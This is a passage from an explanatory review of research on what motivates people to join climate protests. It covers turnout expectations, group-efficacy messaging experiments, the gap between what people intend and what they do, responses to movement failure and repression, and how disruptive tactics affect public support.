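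Before two right-wing rallies in Germany, Hager and co-authors experimentally changed activists' expectations about turnout at the rallies and at the left-wing counter-protests. Right-wing activists became less willing to go when they expected more people from their own side, while left-wing activists became more willing. Neither group responded to the expected size of the opposing crowd. Left-wing politics cannot be the whole explanation, since the climate strikers, whose cause is also popular with the left, responded in the opposite way. The experiment measured intentions, and people may find it easier to say that they will join a protest than to join it.

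Who the other participants are also matters. The messages in Hong Kong and Germany gave a percentage for hundreds of fellow participants, most of them strangers. Cantoni and colleagues thought that students already knew whether their close friends were going, so the experiment did not change their beliefs about those friends. They cite research on Chilean student protests in which participation by peers increased a student's own. A friend who is going can offer company, add some social pressure and make the day more enjoyable, which a large number of strangers cannot. Knowing that three friends are going could therefore make a person more likely to march, even if expecting 50,000 strangers makes that person less likely to.

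A large turnout can still help the movement afterwards. *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders* (Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments conducted around a German national election. People who learned how many had demonstrated saw the climate movement as more effective, especially if they were already more involved, but their environmental attitudes and voting plans didn't change. A high turnout figure can therefore strengthen belief in the group after a march, even if expecting that turnout beforehand gives people less reason to attend.

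For organisers, this makes "we can win" a safer message than "everyone is coming". Perino advises them not to exaggerate expected turnout, and sees the results as support for Fridays for Future's practice of holding many local protests instead of one central one. That inference is reasonable, but the experiment did not compare local and central protests, and local protests also save people a long journey. When success depends on reaching a threshold, it may help to tell people how many more participants the campaign needs, provided that the number is true and within reach. An organiser who needs ten stewards can ask ten people by name.

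## Can campaigns raise belief in the group's power, and do people then act?

Telling people that "we can win" helps a movement only if they believe it and act on it. Experiments can test both by giving some people an encouraging message and then offering everyone the same chance to act.

Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, did this with 31,324 people in the United States. A megastudy tests many messages at once on the same outcomes, which makes them easy to compare. The team invited other researchers to submit ideas and chose 16 with the help of an expert panel. A 17th exercise, writing a letter to a child about one's efforts to keep the planet habitable, served as a benchmark because it had worked well in an earlier study. Each took about five minutes online. The control group spent the time watching a video on how to tie knots.

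### The message that did best

The most consistently effective message combined group efficacy with the emotional benefits of taking part. *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions*, Goldwert and Vlasceanu's supplement to the study, gives the full wording. The message began as a quiz in which participants said whether sharing a video can help fight climate change. They then read "You are right!" or "Wrong!", followed by a statement that it can. They also learned that 80% of Americans favour climate-friendly action, although many people assume the figure is 60%.

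Next they gave a reason why writing to an elected official might help. They read that the Sunrise Movement, an American climate group, had advanced climate policy through the Inflation Reduction Act, that Extinction Rebellion had influenced the policy agenda in Britain, and that "Activism works!" A passage on marches described the whole group's power as "inexhaustible". Finally, they wrote about a time when acting on climate change had given them a warm feeling or a close friendship, or imagined one if they had no such memory.

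Everyone then had the same opportunities to act, in random order. The table shows which message did best on each set of outcomes.

| Outcome | What it included | Best message | Gain over the control group | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public advocacy | Joining a newsletter, sharing a video, committing to talk about climate change and to march | Group efficacy and emotional benefits | 10 points | 0.30 |
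| Political advocacy | Signing a petition, writing to a representative, committing to support climate-friendly candidates | Group efficacy and emotional benefits | 6 points | 0.16 |
| Financial advocacy | Donating, committing to leave a bank that funds fossil fuels | Keeping America's landscapes pure and sacred | 6 points | 0.21 |
| Lifestyle | Committing to eat less red meat and fly less | Correcting mistaken beliefs about what climate change costs households | 6 points | 0.26 |

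The researchers converted every outcome to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them, so a gain of 10 percentage points means that the average score rose by 0.10. It doesn't mean that ten more people in every hundred marched, since part of the gain could come from people who moved a slider from 40 to 50. The last column gives Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.30 means that about 62% of those who saw the message scored above the control group's average, compared with 50% of the control group. That effect is small for one person but useful for a message that costs almost nothing to send to millions.

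The winning message also had an advantage in this test because it argued for each of the actions that the researchers then asked people to take: sharing a video, writing to an official, donating and marching. Another exercise asked people to imagine holding an exhausted migrating bird, which has no obvious connection to signing a petition. Goldwert and colleagues suggest that future studies isolate the effect of drawing attention to particular actions.

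The purity message also worked. It came second to the group efficacy message on both public and political advocacy, but the differences between the two were not statistically significant. It described climate change as a stain on the national parks and included little about what a movement can achieve.

Some messages that might have seemed promising from the earlier surveys did badly. Rees and Bamberg found that guilt predicted willingness to join neighbourhood climate groups, but a message about Americans' shared responsibility for past emissions had no detectable effect on any of the four outcomes. A message that combined injustice with efficacy, and so came closest to SIMCA, did less well than the most effective message. But it was a poor test of the model because it opened with frightening predictions and was meant to make people feel injustice on behalf of children, the elderly and the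 poor, whereas SIMCA concerns injustice done to people's own group.

### Did belief in the group do the work?

The study's exploratory analysis suggested that the winning message worked mainly by raising efficacy beliefs. But participants rated those beliefs after deciding whether to act, so the analysis can't show that the beliefs came first.

A follow-up experiment with about 2,000 people gives better evidence because it tested the components separately. Some participants saw only the material on efficacy, some saw only the material on emotional benefits, and others saw both, with or without the writing exercises. The table shows how much each version raised people's commitments relative to a control group, on a scale from 0 to 100.

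| Version | Attending a march | Leaving a bank that funds fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy only | 2.0 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Emotional benefits only | 1.6 (not significant) | 2.2 (not significant) |
| Both | 8.5 | 7.7 |
| Both, with writing exercises | 7.3 | 7.0 |

For leaving a bank, the effects of the two ingredients roughly add up (4.3 + 2.2 = 6.5). For marching, their combined effect seems larger than the sum of their separate effects (7.3 or 8.5, compared with 3.6), although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. Enjoyment may matter more for a march because it takes a whole day and involves other people. People move their money between banks alone, and knowing that it helps may be reason enough. This account fits the finding that, among the Zurich students, enjoying protest and believing in the climate strikes' success were the two best predictors of having taken part.

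The writing exercises added nothing, which is convenient for campaigners, who can seldom get the public to write paragraphs about friendship.

### Letters, donations and the next two weeks

Most of the outcomes in the megastudy were promises or self-reports. In the control group, which saw only material about knots, 65% committed to attending climate marches, but the share of Americans who attend one is far lower. Only 22% of the same group said they had signed up for a climate newsletter, which takes a few seconds.

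Two outcomes involved real behaviour, and the efficacy message was not the most effective for either. Participants could type a letter that the researchers would forward to their representative. The most effective message for this presented protecting the environment as patriotic and climate change as a threat to the American way of life. It multiplied the odds of writing by 1.27, which would raise the share of people who wrote from 41% to about 47%. Participants could also split $10 between themselves and an environmental organisation. The purity message raised the average donation most, by about 70 cents.

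Neither act required much of participants. The letter could be a single sentence, and the researchers carried out the choices of only 100 people, so each participant had about one chance in 300 of losing any money by being generous. Both analyses were exploratory, but they suggest that the message that gets the most promises may not get the most letters or money.

Results also differed by party. Among Democrats, the efficacy message raised public advocacy by 9 points and political advocacy by 4. Among Republicans, most messages did little, but the purity message raised financial advocacy by 7 points. Social identity theory would predict this difference. A story about the Sunrise Movement's victories shows Democrats that their side can win, but many Republicans would see those victories as the other side's.

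Two weeks later the team invited everyone back, and about a quarter returned (8,161 people, or roughly 450 for each message). The researchers found no difference between the control group and any other group. Goldwert and colleagues attribute this to the small sample, but that is only part of the explanation, because a comparison between two groups of about 450 would detect an effect of 0.30 about 99 times in 100. The people who returned were younger than the original sample and may have differed in other ways, but the most likely explanation is that most of the effect had faded.

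People also dropped out of the original survey at slightly different rates depending on which message they saw, which can bias a comparison. The main results for the efficacy and purity messages remained after a strict correction for this, but several weaker results did not.

### Why information about impact did less elsewhere

Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, also compared 17 exercises, with 7,624 Americans, but their results on efficacy were less encouraging. Some participants learned from a text or a quiz how much various actions reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Others received information about their carbon footprint. All of these groups came to think that the actions had more impact, but they did not intend to do more of them.

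In the exercise that raised intentions most, participants imagined living through a future disaster that climate action could have prevented. They became angrier, more afraid and more willing to act, but did not come to believe their actions would have more impact. Sinclair and colleagues concluded that changing beliefs about impact may be neither necessary nor sufficient to motivate people.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, partly because they raised different beliefs. Sinclair and colleagues asked how much good an action would do if many people did it. Someone can be certain that emissions would fall if millions of people gave up flying, and equally certain that millions of people won't give it up. Group efficacy includes the belief that the group will manage to act together. The stories about the Sunrise Movement and Extinction Rebellion offered evidence for that belief,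 but a table of emissions saved by vegan meals does not.

Material about benefits also helped in both studies. In the follow-up to the megastudy, the efficacy material raised commitments to march only when researchers combined it with emotional benefits. Sinclair and colleagues asked people to list ways that climate-friendly behaviour might improve their health, happiness, relationships or finances over the next six months, and this exercise raised both perceived impact and intentions.

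Differences between the samples explain less. Sinclair and colleagues recruited only people who believed in climate change, and more liberals than conservatives. But the winning message in the megastudy worked among Democrats, which suggests that such people are not already too committed for information about efficacy to move them.

The choice of outcomes probably matters more. Both teams tested the letter to a child. In the smaller study it was the second-best way to raise intentions, including intentions to volunteer, donate and contact representatives. In the megastudy it raised financial advocacy and lifestyle commitments but not political advocacy, and its effect on public advocacy disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The exercise can therefore look powerful or weak depending on whether researchers ask people what they intend to do more of or give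 them a petition to sign.

### When people say yes and do nothing

Anspach and Draguljic measured both what people said they would do and what they did a few minutes later. They ran two online experiments in March 2020, one with 685 Americans aged 18 to 30 on plastic waste, the other with 852 American women on school supplies for poor children. A control group read nothing. Other participants read an appeal from an invented organisation. The appeal credited progress to one person, to the participants' own group (young people or women), or to the organisation itself.

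The group appeal raised group efficacy in both experiments, by 0.49 and 0.84 points on a scale from 0 to 12. The story about one person also raised it, by about 0.5 points each time, and both appeals raised self-efficacy too. Anspach and Draguljic consider that group efficacy and self-efficacy may not really be separate beliefs, and that people may mainly conclude that something can be done, whoever does it.

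People with more group efficacy were more likely to say they would sign a petition. The researchers then offered them a real petition, information about volunteering and the chance to donate part of their $1 payment. The two experiments tested 18 possible links between a type of efficacy and a real action. Only two were statistically significant: women with more group efficacy were more likely to donate, and women with more self-efficacy were more likely to sign. About one significant link would be expected by chance alone.

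Even the link between group efficacy and donating did little to help the organisation. Each additional point of group efficacy was associated with a 2.8-percentage-point higher chance of donating, so the group appeal should have raised the chance of donating by about 2.3 percentage points by increasing efficacy. But people who read the appeal were also about 6.7 percentage points less likely to donate for reasons unrelated to efficacy. That estimate narrowly missed statistical significance. If it is accurate, the appeal reduced the number of donations overall. In the first experiment, all three appeals made people less likely to ask for information about volunteering.

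Anspach and Draguljic suggest that readers who did not come to feel more capable were left with a description of a problem and a sense that nothing could be done. A simpler possible reason is that, unlike the control group, these readers had just read a fundraising appeal from an organisation they had never heard of, which may have put them on their guard when the request came.

These experiments are a reason for caution about the many efficacy studies that measure only intentions, and so is an earlier experiment in 63 countries, which Sinclair and colleagues describe. Participants could work through arithmetic sheets to earn donations for tree planting. None of the 11 messages increased the amount of work people did, and several reduced it. The message designed to provoke negative emotions was among those that reduced it, although it was the most effective at making people willing to share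 information about climate change.

Sinclair and colleagues tested an exercise meant to help people act on their intentions. Participants chose a goal, pictured the obstacles and planned how to get round them. Planning a collective action such as volunteering raised intentions, but the study did not check whether people carried out their plans. In the megastudy, the later a request came in the sequence, the fewer people agreed to it, whichever message they had seen. A campaign that wants letters to politicians should probably ask for them first and leave the newsletter for the end.

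### A weekend with other activists

A five-minute message can give people a reason to believe in a group, but it doesn't give them a group to act with. Hamann and colleagues studied a coaching programme for people who already belonged to a group. In 2017 and 2018, pairs of student coaches visited 36 sustainability groups at German universities. Over two to four days, the coaches worked with members on teamwork and project planning, taught them how to push for change on campus, and helped them picture a sustainable university.

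After the weekend, members rated their group's efficacy 0.33 points higher on a seven-point scale, or about 5% of the scale's length. The group appeals that Anspach and Draguljic tested raised group efficacy by 4% and 7%, so a whole weekend raised this belief about as much as reading a few sentences on a screen. The comparison is rough, since the questions differed and the students were already committed, but it suggests that the belief is fairly easy to raise, at least for an hour or a week.

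The weekend gave students other things that a message can't. Their largest gain, 1.14 points, was in skills such as managing a project and knowing how their university works. Identification with the group and participatory efficacy each rose by 0.38 points. Students also reported slightly more protesting and volunteering, and about half an hour more work a week for their group. None of these increases in activity met the strict threshold the researchers set because they were testing many hypotheses, and habits such as buying seasonal food did not change. Only 34 people answered a questionnaire six months later. Their participatory efficacy and volunteering were still higher than before the coaching, but those who replied are likely to be the ones who stayed active.

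The groups also held more events. Among the 28 with complete records, the average number advertised on Facebook rose from 12 in the 18 months before the coaching to 17 in the 18 months after. This increase is not quite reliable either. Fridays for Future was also spreading through Germany during part of the later period, which could have made student groups busier even without coaching.

When the researchers analysed the beliefs together, stronger identification and participatory efficacy went with more volunteering before the coaching, but greater group efficacy went with less. Hamann and colleagues see this negative link as a sign of Olson's free-rider problem. The beliefs overlap a good deal, so the negative coefficient may mean little, but it fits the worry that praising a group's achievements can make its members feel unneeded.

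Students with more participatory efficacy, the sense that the group needed them, were also more likely to feel burned out, probably because they did more. Those with more group efficacy were less likely to feel burned out. A group that persuades each member that everything depends on them may get more work from them for a while and then lose them. Coaches or organisers would do better to give people a definite task and show them that others are doing theirs.

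Members also had stronger efficacy beliefs at universities that already funded a sustainability office and at universities with fewer students. Students at a small university may be right to think they can change it, in which case their confidence comes more from their circumstances than from any message.

### Did the lockdowns teach people that they could act?

Whole populations experienced acting together during the first COVID-19 lockdowns. In *Has the COVID-19 pandemic strengthened confidence in managing the climate crisis?*, Moser and Seebauer (2022) examined whether people who felt capable of dealing with the pandemic also came to feel more capable of dealing with climate change.

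A May 2020 survey of 1,016 people in German-speaking Switzerland found that those who thought they had made a useful contribution to the joint effort against the pandemic also tended to think they could contribute to protecting the climate. The coefficient was 0.31 after controlling for how climate-friendly people considered themselves. People who were confident that they could help protect the climate were also somewhat more supportive of drastic climate policies. But a single survey can't show whether people gained this confidence during lockdown or are just confident in general.

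The second study is more informative because it began before the lockdown. It surveyed 113 Austrian secondary school students about the climate in February or March 2020 and again in May, so the researchers could compare students who had started with the same self-efficacy about the climate. Among these, students who felt more capable as individuals of dealing with the pandemic had higher climate self-efficacy in May, by about 0.2 points for each extra point of pandemic self-efficacy. Hope and helplessness about the pandemic carried over to the climate in much the same way.

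Group efficacy did not carry over significantly from the pandemic to the climate. The estimates were 0.14 and 0.21, depending on the analysis, and the larger is close to the figure for self-efficacy, so a bigger sample might well have shown an effect. For participatory efficacy, the result depended on how strongly students believed that governments could manage both crises effectively in the short term. Among students one point above average in this belief, each extra point of confidence about the pandemic went with 0.38 points more confidence about the climate, compared with 0.08 points less among students one point below average.

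Success in one campaign may therefore encourage people in another only if they think both can be won in the same way. The evidence for this is weak. The researchers asked about the pandemic only once, in the same questionnaire as the second set of climate questions, so students who were in a good mood that day may have rated everything highly. The study also had no comparison group, because everyone was under lockdown, and it did not measure activism.

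Confidence in the group might also not have carried over because the questions asked about different groups. The climate questions asked what students could achieve with other young people, while the pandemic questions asked about people in general. The lockdown was also required by law, so a student could have learned from it that a country can change its habits in a week under government orders, without learning anything about what young people can do when the government would rather wait.

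## What do people do when they think the movement is losing?

Suppose the woman in the example went to the climate march and several more, but emissions are still rising two years later. SIMCA predicts that she will be less willing to march again because she has lost some confidence in the group. She might instead decide that legal marches are useless and start breaking the rules, or she might keep marching because winning was never her only reason for going.

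The nothing-to-lose hypothesis in psychology is that hopeless people turn to rule-breaking. Much of the debate goes back to *Explaining Radical Group Behaviour* (Tausch, Becker and colleagues, 2011). The paper found that, in several conflicts, including one between British Muslims and their government over foreign policy, people with more confidence in their group were more willing to take normative (rule-abiding) action and less willing to take non-normative (rule-breaking) action. Anger was associated mainly with normative action, and contempt with non-normative action. People who are angry with a government may still hope to persuade it, while those who feel contempt for it have given up on it and so have less reason to keep to its rules.

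Despair alone is probably not enough to make people break the rules, though. If the woman thinks no tactic will work, blocking a road is as pointless as marching, and riskier. She has a reason to do it only if she thinks disruption could succeed where marching failed. This fits the surveys by Lucarini and colleagues in Chile and Italy, in which people were much more willing to take non-normative action if they thought it worked.

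### Protesting to build the movement

Saab, Tausch and colleagues (2015), in *Acting in solidarity*, studied people who act on behalf of a disadvantaged group they don't belong to. They distinguished the belief that protest can bring about social change (a form of group efficacy) from the belief that protest strengthens the movement, whether or not it wins its demand (identity consolidation efficacy).

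A march that doesn't change the law may still attract new members and bring the marchers closer together, so someone who expects the government to ignore it still has a reason to go. That reason is partly connected to winning, since a stronger movement may win later, but it doesn't depend on the current campaign's chances.

*A fight against all odds* (Dono, Ayanian and Tausch, 2025) describes research in authoritarian countries, where governments rarely give in to protesters. Group efficacy was unrelated to people's willingness to protest there, while identity consolidation efficacy and participatory efficacy mattered more. Similar beliefs may also have kept anti-Iraq War activists going after they failed to get the troops withdrawn.

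### What Extinction Rebellion's subscribers said

Davies-Rommetveit, Douch and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions*, tested these ideas on people who had good reason to feel they were losing. In December 2024 and January 2025, they surveyed subscribers to the mailing list of Extinction Rebellion UK, a group known for disruptive but non-violent protest. On a scale from 1 to 5, subscribers rated British climate activism at only 2.5 on average for achieving its political goals and 3.1 for strengthening the movement. Their willingness to take normative action, such as demonstrating or signing a petition, still averaged 4.1, compared with 2.3 for non-normative action, such as blocking streets.

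The table gives standardized coefficients for how strongly each belief, feeling or experience predicted willingness to act when the researchers analysed them all together. The emotions are about how the criminal justice system treats climate protesters.

| Predictor | Normative action | Non-normative action |
|---|---|---|
| Group efficacy | .05 (not significant) | .03 (not significant) |
| Identity consolidation efficacy | .11 | .07 |
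| Participatory efficacy | .07 | .10 |
| Identification with the movement | .06 | .03 (not significant) |
| Anger or outrage | .17 | .09 |
| Contempt | .01 (not significant) | .12 |
| Fear | .01 (not significant) | −.10 |
| Past involvement in the group | .24 | .18 |
| Personal experience of repression | −.05 (not significant) | .30 |

Subscribers were slightly more willing to break the rules if they thought that protest strengthens the movement or that their own participation mattered, and group efficacy made no significant difference. These results did not support the researchers' nothing-to-lose hypothesis that subscribers with less efficacy of any kind would be more willing to break the rules. Contempt, however, predicted only non-normative action, as Tausch and colleagues would expect.

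One explanation is that Extinction Rebellion is known for disruption. If members follow their group's norms, as SIMPEA predicts, those who believe in this group should be more willing to break the law with it. The two sets of findings may also concern different behaviour. According to Dono and colleagues, the link between low efficacy and non-normative action in the 2011 research was clearest for violence, which the Extinction Rebellion survey did not cover.

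Group efficacy did not predict normative action either, contrary to SIMCA. Davies-Rommetveit and colleagues suggest that hope of political success may stop mattering to activists who have won little and face harsher laws. But the survey is not well suited to showing this, because group efficacy correlated at .61 with identity consolidation efficacy and the questions about them were similar. For example, better media coverage of activism counted as a political goal, while greater public support for the movement counted as strengthening it. On its own, group efficacy correlated weakly with willingness to take normative (.17) and non-normative (.11) action.

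The researchers also suggest that people who want to build the movement prefer low-risk action, while those who think their own contribution matters are more willing to break the rules. But the coefficients in the table differ too little to support this.

### Who is missing from the survey

Extinction Rebellion emailed 160,103 subscribers. Only 1,662 of them, about 1%, started the survey, and the researchers could use the answers of 1,375.

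The survey's respondents were much older than the people who join the group's protests. Davies-Rommetveit and colleagues report that 44% were 65 or over, compared with 8% of protesters surveyed in 2019 and 17% in 2023. Respondents were closer to the protesters in gender, ethnicity and education. But no earlier survey can show whether they were more hopeful or more determined than the 99% who did not respond.

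People who had given up would be the least likely to answer the survey, and some would have left the mailing list. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 members think the movement is winning and 1,000 think it is losing. After a year, 800 of the first group are still involved, but only 400 of the second. If everyone who stayed is equally willing to protest, a survey of those 1,200 people will show no link between group efficacy and willingness to protest, even though members who thought the movement was losing were three times as likely to leave. The survey can therefore help explain what motivates people who stay in a movement with poor prospects, but not how many leave.

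The figures for rule-breaking could be too high or too low. People who had been arrested may have been especially keen to take part in the survey, and 13% of respondents said that police had arrested them as climate protesters. Others may have been reluctant to admit, even in an anonymous survey, that they were willing to break the law.

### Supporters outside activist groups

The Australian panel in *Youth, personality and collective victimhood distinguish support for radical climate action* is less exposed to this problem because its 1,427 climate supporters came from the general population. Like identification and group efficacy, SIMCA's other predictors were more closely linked to conventional action than to radical action. Moral conviction had coefficients of .21 for conventional action and .06 for radical action, and anger had coefficients of .10 and .06.

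The link between group efficacy and radical action was close to zero, whereas it should have been negative if hopelessness made people radical. The 56 people who scored above the midpoint for radical action rated the movement's efficacy at 5.05 out of 7, and everyone else rated it at 4.92, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who thought that powerful interests had captured the government were no more radical than others once the analysis included the other predictors. The more radical supporters' warmth towards their opponents is also evidence against contempt as a motive. But with so few radical respondents, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

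A study that followed the same people over time gave some support to the prediction that people do less when they lose hope. When a person's belief in the movement rose, their willingness to take conventional action tended to rise later, and no other predictor the researchers tested had this effect. If falls in confidence work the same way, people who come to think the movement is losing will gradually withdraw. But people who became more willing to act also tended to become more confident, angrier and more attached to the movement afterwards. A supporter who stops going to marches for an unrelated reason, such as a new job, may therefore lose faith in them later.

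Herbert and Pourhasanzade (2026), in *Do Radical Ideas Lead to Support for Radical Actions*, found further evidence against the nothing-to-lose hypothesis. In their survey of 1,163 people in the UK, those who felt more able to influence their local government were also more supportive of radical environmental protest (a coefficient of .15). The researchers conclude that such support comes from hope rather than despair.

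That conclusion may be too strong. One of the three statements used to measure support was that direct action becomes necessary "if governments will not listen", and a person can agree with that while finding their own council quite responsive. People who tend to agree with any questionnaire statement would also score highly on both measures. Approving of people who break the law is also much easier than joining them.

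### Reading that protest fails

Dono and colleagues ran two experiments in the UK that changed people's beliefs about whether climate protest works. The first had 169 participants, mostly young, and the second had 267, with an average age of 41. Everyone read two fictional news articles based partly on real events. One described climate protests that had either succeeded or failed, and quoted an expert who drew the matching conclusion. The other described police treating protesters either aggressively or with respect.

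The articles about success raised group efficacy by 0.61 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.69 in the second, compared with the articles about failure. But people who read about failure were not significantly less willing to act within the rules or more willing to break them.

The researchers found indirect effects instead. In the first experiment, reading about success strengthened people's belief that protest builds the movement, from 3.23 to 3.58 on a five-point scale. In the second, it strengthened their belief in the value of their own contribution, from 2.76 to 3.14. People who held these beliefs more strongly were more willing to take normative action, so the researchers infer that news of success can motivate people by strengthening these beliefs.

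This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because beliefs and willingness were only correlated, and the two experiments pointed to different beliefs. A small overall effect also remains possible. The researchers planned the second experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations, but even the most effective message in the megastudy by Goldwert and colleagues raised public advocacy by only 0.30.

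The second experiment also found a sign of free riding. Reading about success reduced the sense of a moral duty to act among people who identified only weakly with the climate movement, but not among strong identifiers. Success stories may therefore suit a members' newsletter better than a recruitment leaflet. But in the first experiment, they seemed to motivate people partly by increasing their sense of duty, so the free-riding result needs replicating before organisers rely on it.

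### When protest becomes riskier

A movement that isn't winning may also face repression, meaning measures that prevent or restrict protest, such as surveillance, arrests, fines and prison sentences. Davies-Rommetveit and colleagues cite a finding that 17% of protests in the UK between 2019 and 2024 led to arrests, compared with an international average of 6.3%. Repression could deter people by frightening them or provoke them by making them angry.

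Among Extinction Rebellion's subscribers, it was associated with both. Those who expected more repression felt more anger, contempt and fear. Multiplying along the paths gives the indirect effects on willingness to break the rules:

- through anger: .26 × .09 = .02
- through contempt: .22 × .12 = .03
- through fear: .24 × −.10 = −.02

The total is only about .03, because fear cancels much of the effect of the other two emotions. The researchers nevertheless conclude that repression mostly motivates committed activists, and their main evidence is the coefficient of .30 for personal experience of repression. A third of respondents said they had experienced surveillance, 7% had paid fines and 1% had been to jail.

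Reverse causation is at least as plausible. Police are more likely to arrest people who block roads than people who sign petitions, so those arrested may be people who were already willing to break the law. The researchers controlled for past involvement in the group, but their measure covered activities such as attending events, handing out leaflets and volunteering, not rule-breaking. Among younger activists only, those with more experience of repression were less willing to take normative action. The researchers had not predicted this result and want other studies to check it.

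The experiments by Dono and colleagues avoid reverse causation. Reading about aggressive policing raised moral outrage from 2.63 to 4.22 in the first experiment and from 2.72 to 3.38 in the second, especially among people who identified with the climate movement. But reading about it also weakened participatory efficacy in the first experiment and identity consolidation efficacy in the second. Willingness to act did not change significantly in either experiment, perhaps because outrage and discouragement cancelled out.

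The German surveys by Uysal and colleagues linked non-confrontational action to the threat from climate change, which is roughly what people expect if the movement loses. They linked confrontational action to the expected risk of arrest or police violence. In the second survey, of 298 people, these links (coefficients of .26 and .15) were weaker than those with activist identity (.48 and .58), and group efficacy predicted neither kind of action. The researchers suggest that people who expect rough treatment from the police whatever they do may as well choose the tactic that puts more pressure on the government.

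Their two experiments, with 182 and 222 participants, also used invented newspaper articles. Some participants read that the effects of climate change would be worse or come sooner than expected, but this did not significantly change how threatened they felt. Most were probably worried already. The experiments therefore can't show whether a greater sense of threat makes people act.

The articles about police violence raised the perceived risk of protesting by only 0.24 and 0.32 points on a five-point scale. People who had read about violence were slightly less willing to take confrontational action (2.28 compared with 2.37, and 2.41 compared with 2.52), but neither difference was significant.

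The 12-country analysis that Fritsche cites suggests that repression may still discourage the wider public. A crackdown could therefore leave a smaller movement whose members are more willing to take risks. Their disruptive protests may then put off onlookers.

### After a defeat

The DIME model, developed by Winnifred Louis and other psychologists, describes how members respond when their movement fails. Some stop seeing themselves as members (disidentification), and some look for new tactics (innovation). Others become more convinced that the cause is a matter of right and wrong (moralization), or work harder for it (energization). According to *Youth, personality and collective victimhood*, the model predicts that failure can make people more willing to take radical action by lowering their confidence and by strengthening their moral conviction.

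A model that allows for so many reactions is hard to prove wrong unless it also predicts who will react in which way. How strongly people identify with the group may help predict this. *When social movements fail or succeed* (Carvacho, González and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study of a failed collective action. People who identified strongly with the unsuccessful group were more likely than others both to act in conventional ways and to justify radical methods.

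Carvacho and colleagues tested reactions to failure in two experiments in Chile. The first involved 368 university students who identified with the country's student movement, about half of whom took part in its actions. Some read an invented report that cited public support and government spending on education as signs that the movement had succeeded. Others read that it had failed, and a control group read a report that implied neither.

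Students who read that the movement had succeeded rated the group's efficacy at 4.05 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.73 among those who read that it had failed. On average, the news made no significant difference to their willingness to act. But after reading of failure, students who already took part in the movement's actions became more willing to do so again, while those who had only sympathised became less willing to take normative action. If this is right, a defeat widens the gap between a movement's core and its sympathisers. An organiser who judges morale by the people at the next meeting would then be too optimistic, because the discouraged sympathisers would have stayed at home.

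The evidence for this pattern is thin. It was statistically significant for non-normative action (*p* = .038) but not for normative action (*p* = .089). The researchers ran 16 tests of whether different kinds of students reacted differently to the report, and only this one was significant, when about one would be expected by chance alone.

The second experiment did not reproduce this result. The researchers set up tents on a campus in Santiago and invited 169 students to hear about a campaign against air pollution by a fictitious environmental organisation. They asked a random half to record a short slogan for the campaign. A week later, the students read either that the campaign had won a meeting with the authorities or that it had failed to get one. Those who had recorded a slogan did not react to failure differently from those who hadn't. They also became less willing to take part in future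 collective action, whatever the campaign's outcome.

Reading one sentence into a microphone is a very weak form of participation, so this experiment provides little evidence about people who have spent years in a movement. Some of the students may have felt they had done their share.

Carvacho and colleagues also describe a model in which success in small actions gives people the shared identity and confidence to attempt larger ones. This suggests that a movement losing its main campaign could choose some goals it can reach in the meantime, such as getting a university to sell its shares in oil companies. Their first experiment supports only part of this, because news of success made students more confident in the movement but no more willing to act for it. But those students had only read about a victory, and people who helped win one may respond more strongly.

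## Do visible activists widen or narrow the group that others will join?

People who think of themselves as activists are much more willing to act than people who don't. But outsiders also notice that identity, and may decide the cause is for other people. The woman in the example has now been marching for two years. Her neighbour worries about emissions as much as she does, but he sees marches as something people like her do.

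Suppose a campaign has 50 members and 1,000 sympathisers. A distinctive name and uniform bring the members closer together, so 30 of them come to each event instead of 20. The uniform also makes sympathisers feel out of place, so only 20 of them come instead of 30. Total attendance stays at 50. The organisers may still think the uniform is a success, because they talk to members every week and seldom hear from the sympathisers who stay away.

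### What people picture when they hear "activist"

Jarrett (2014), in *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists*, reports on 2013 research by Nadia Bashir and colleagues, which found that Americans and Canadians pictured a typical feminist or environmentalist as eccentric, militant and unhygienic. In one study, students read an article about the obstacles women face, supposedly by a feminist who either took part in rallies or held social events to raise money. Students who were told she took part in rallies saw her as more militant and eccentric, and were less inclined to act for women's rights themselves. A study of 140 Americans found much the same for an environmentalist. It also suggested that readers resisted his arguments partly because they didn't want to be associated with him.

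The two descriptions differed in what the activist did, so these readers may have disliked the rallies rather than the person. However, participants in Corral's thesis, *Perceptions of environmentalists and environmental activists*, held generally positive stereotypes of both groups.

### How far the damage spreads

The evidence that extreme protest puts people off is stronger. In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) report six experiments in which such protest reduced support for the movement. Observers thought the actions immoral and felt less emotionally connected to the movement, so they identified with it less and supported it less. In five of the six experiments, they also became less supportive of the movement's central cause. Their earlier views on the issue made little difference, so extreme protest also put off potential recruits.

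*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes an experiment that tested how a representative sample of 8,001 people in France reacted to a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies.

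Other researchers found damage only to the activists. In a survey experiment on mass obstruction, Joly found that the public disliked the tactic but did not significantly change its view of the activists' goals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Jarren Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in the UK. Disruptive protest alienated people from the protesters, but the researchers found no evidence that it reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action. With samples of that size, however, researchers can easily miss a small effect. If they had split the UK sample into two equal groups, they would probably have missed a difference below about 0.17 standard deviations. The French experiment could detect much smaller differences, so its finding that the damage spreads beyond the activists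 deserves more weight, at least for France.

People's identity and their policy views can also move in opposite directions. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a British study in which people read real news articles about activists, mostly from Just Stop Oil. Readers identified less as environmentalists but became more supportive of policy, and the researchers thought the gain in support mattered more. They suspect that readers were mainly thinking "I'm not like these environmentalists", which need not mean that they cared less about the environment. The loss of identity would be more worrying for a campaign that needs members than for one that needs votes.

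### Sceptics have an identity too

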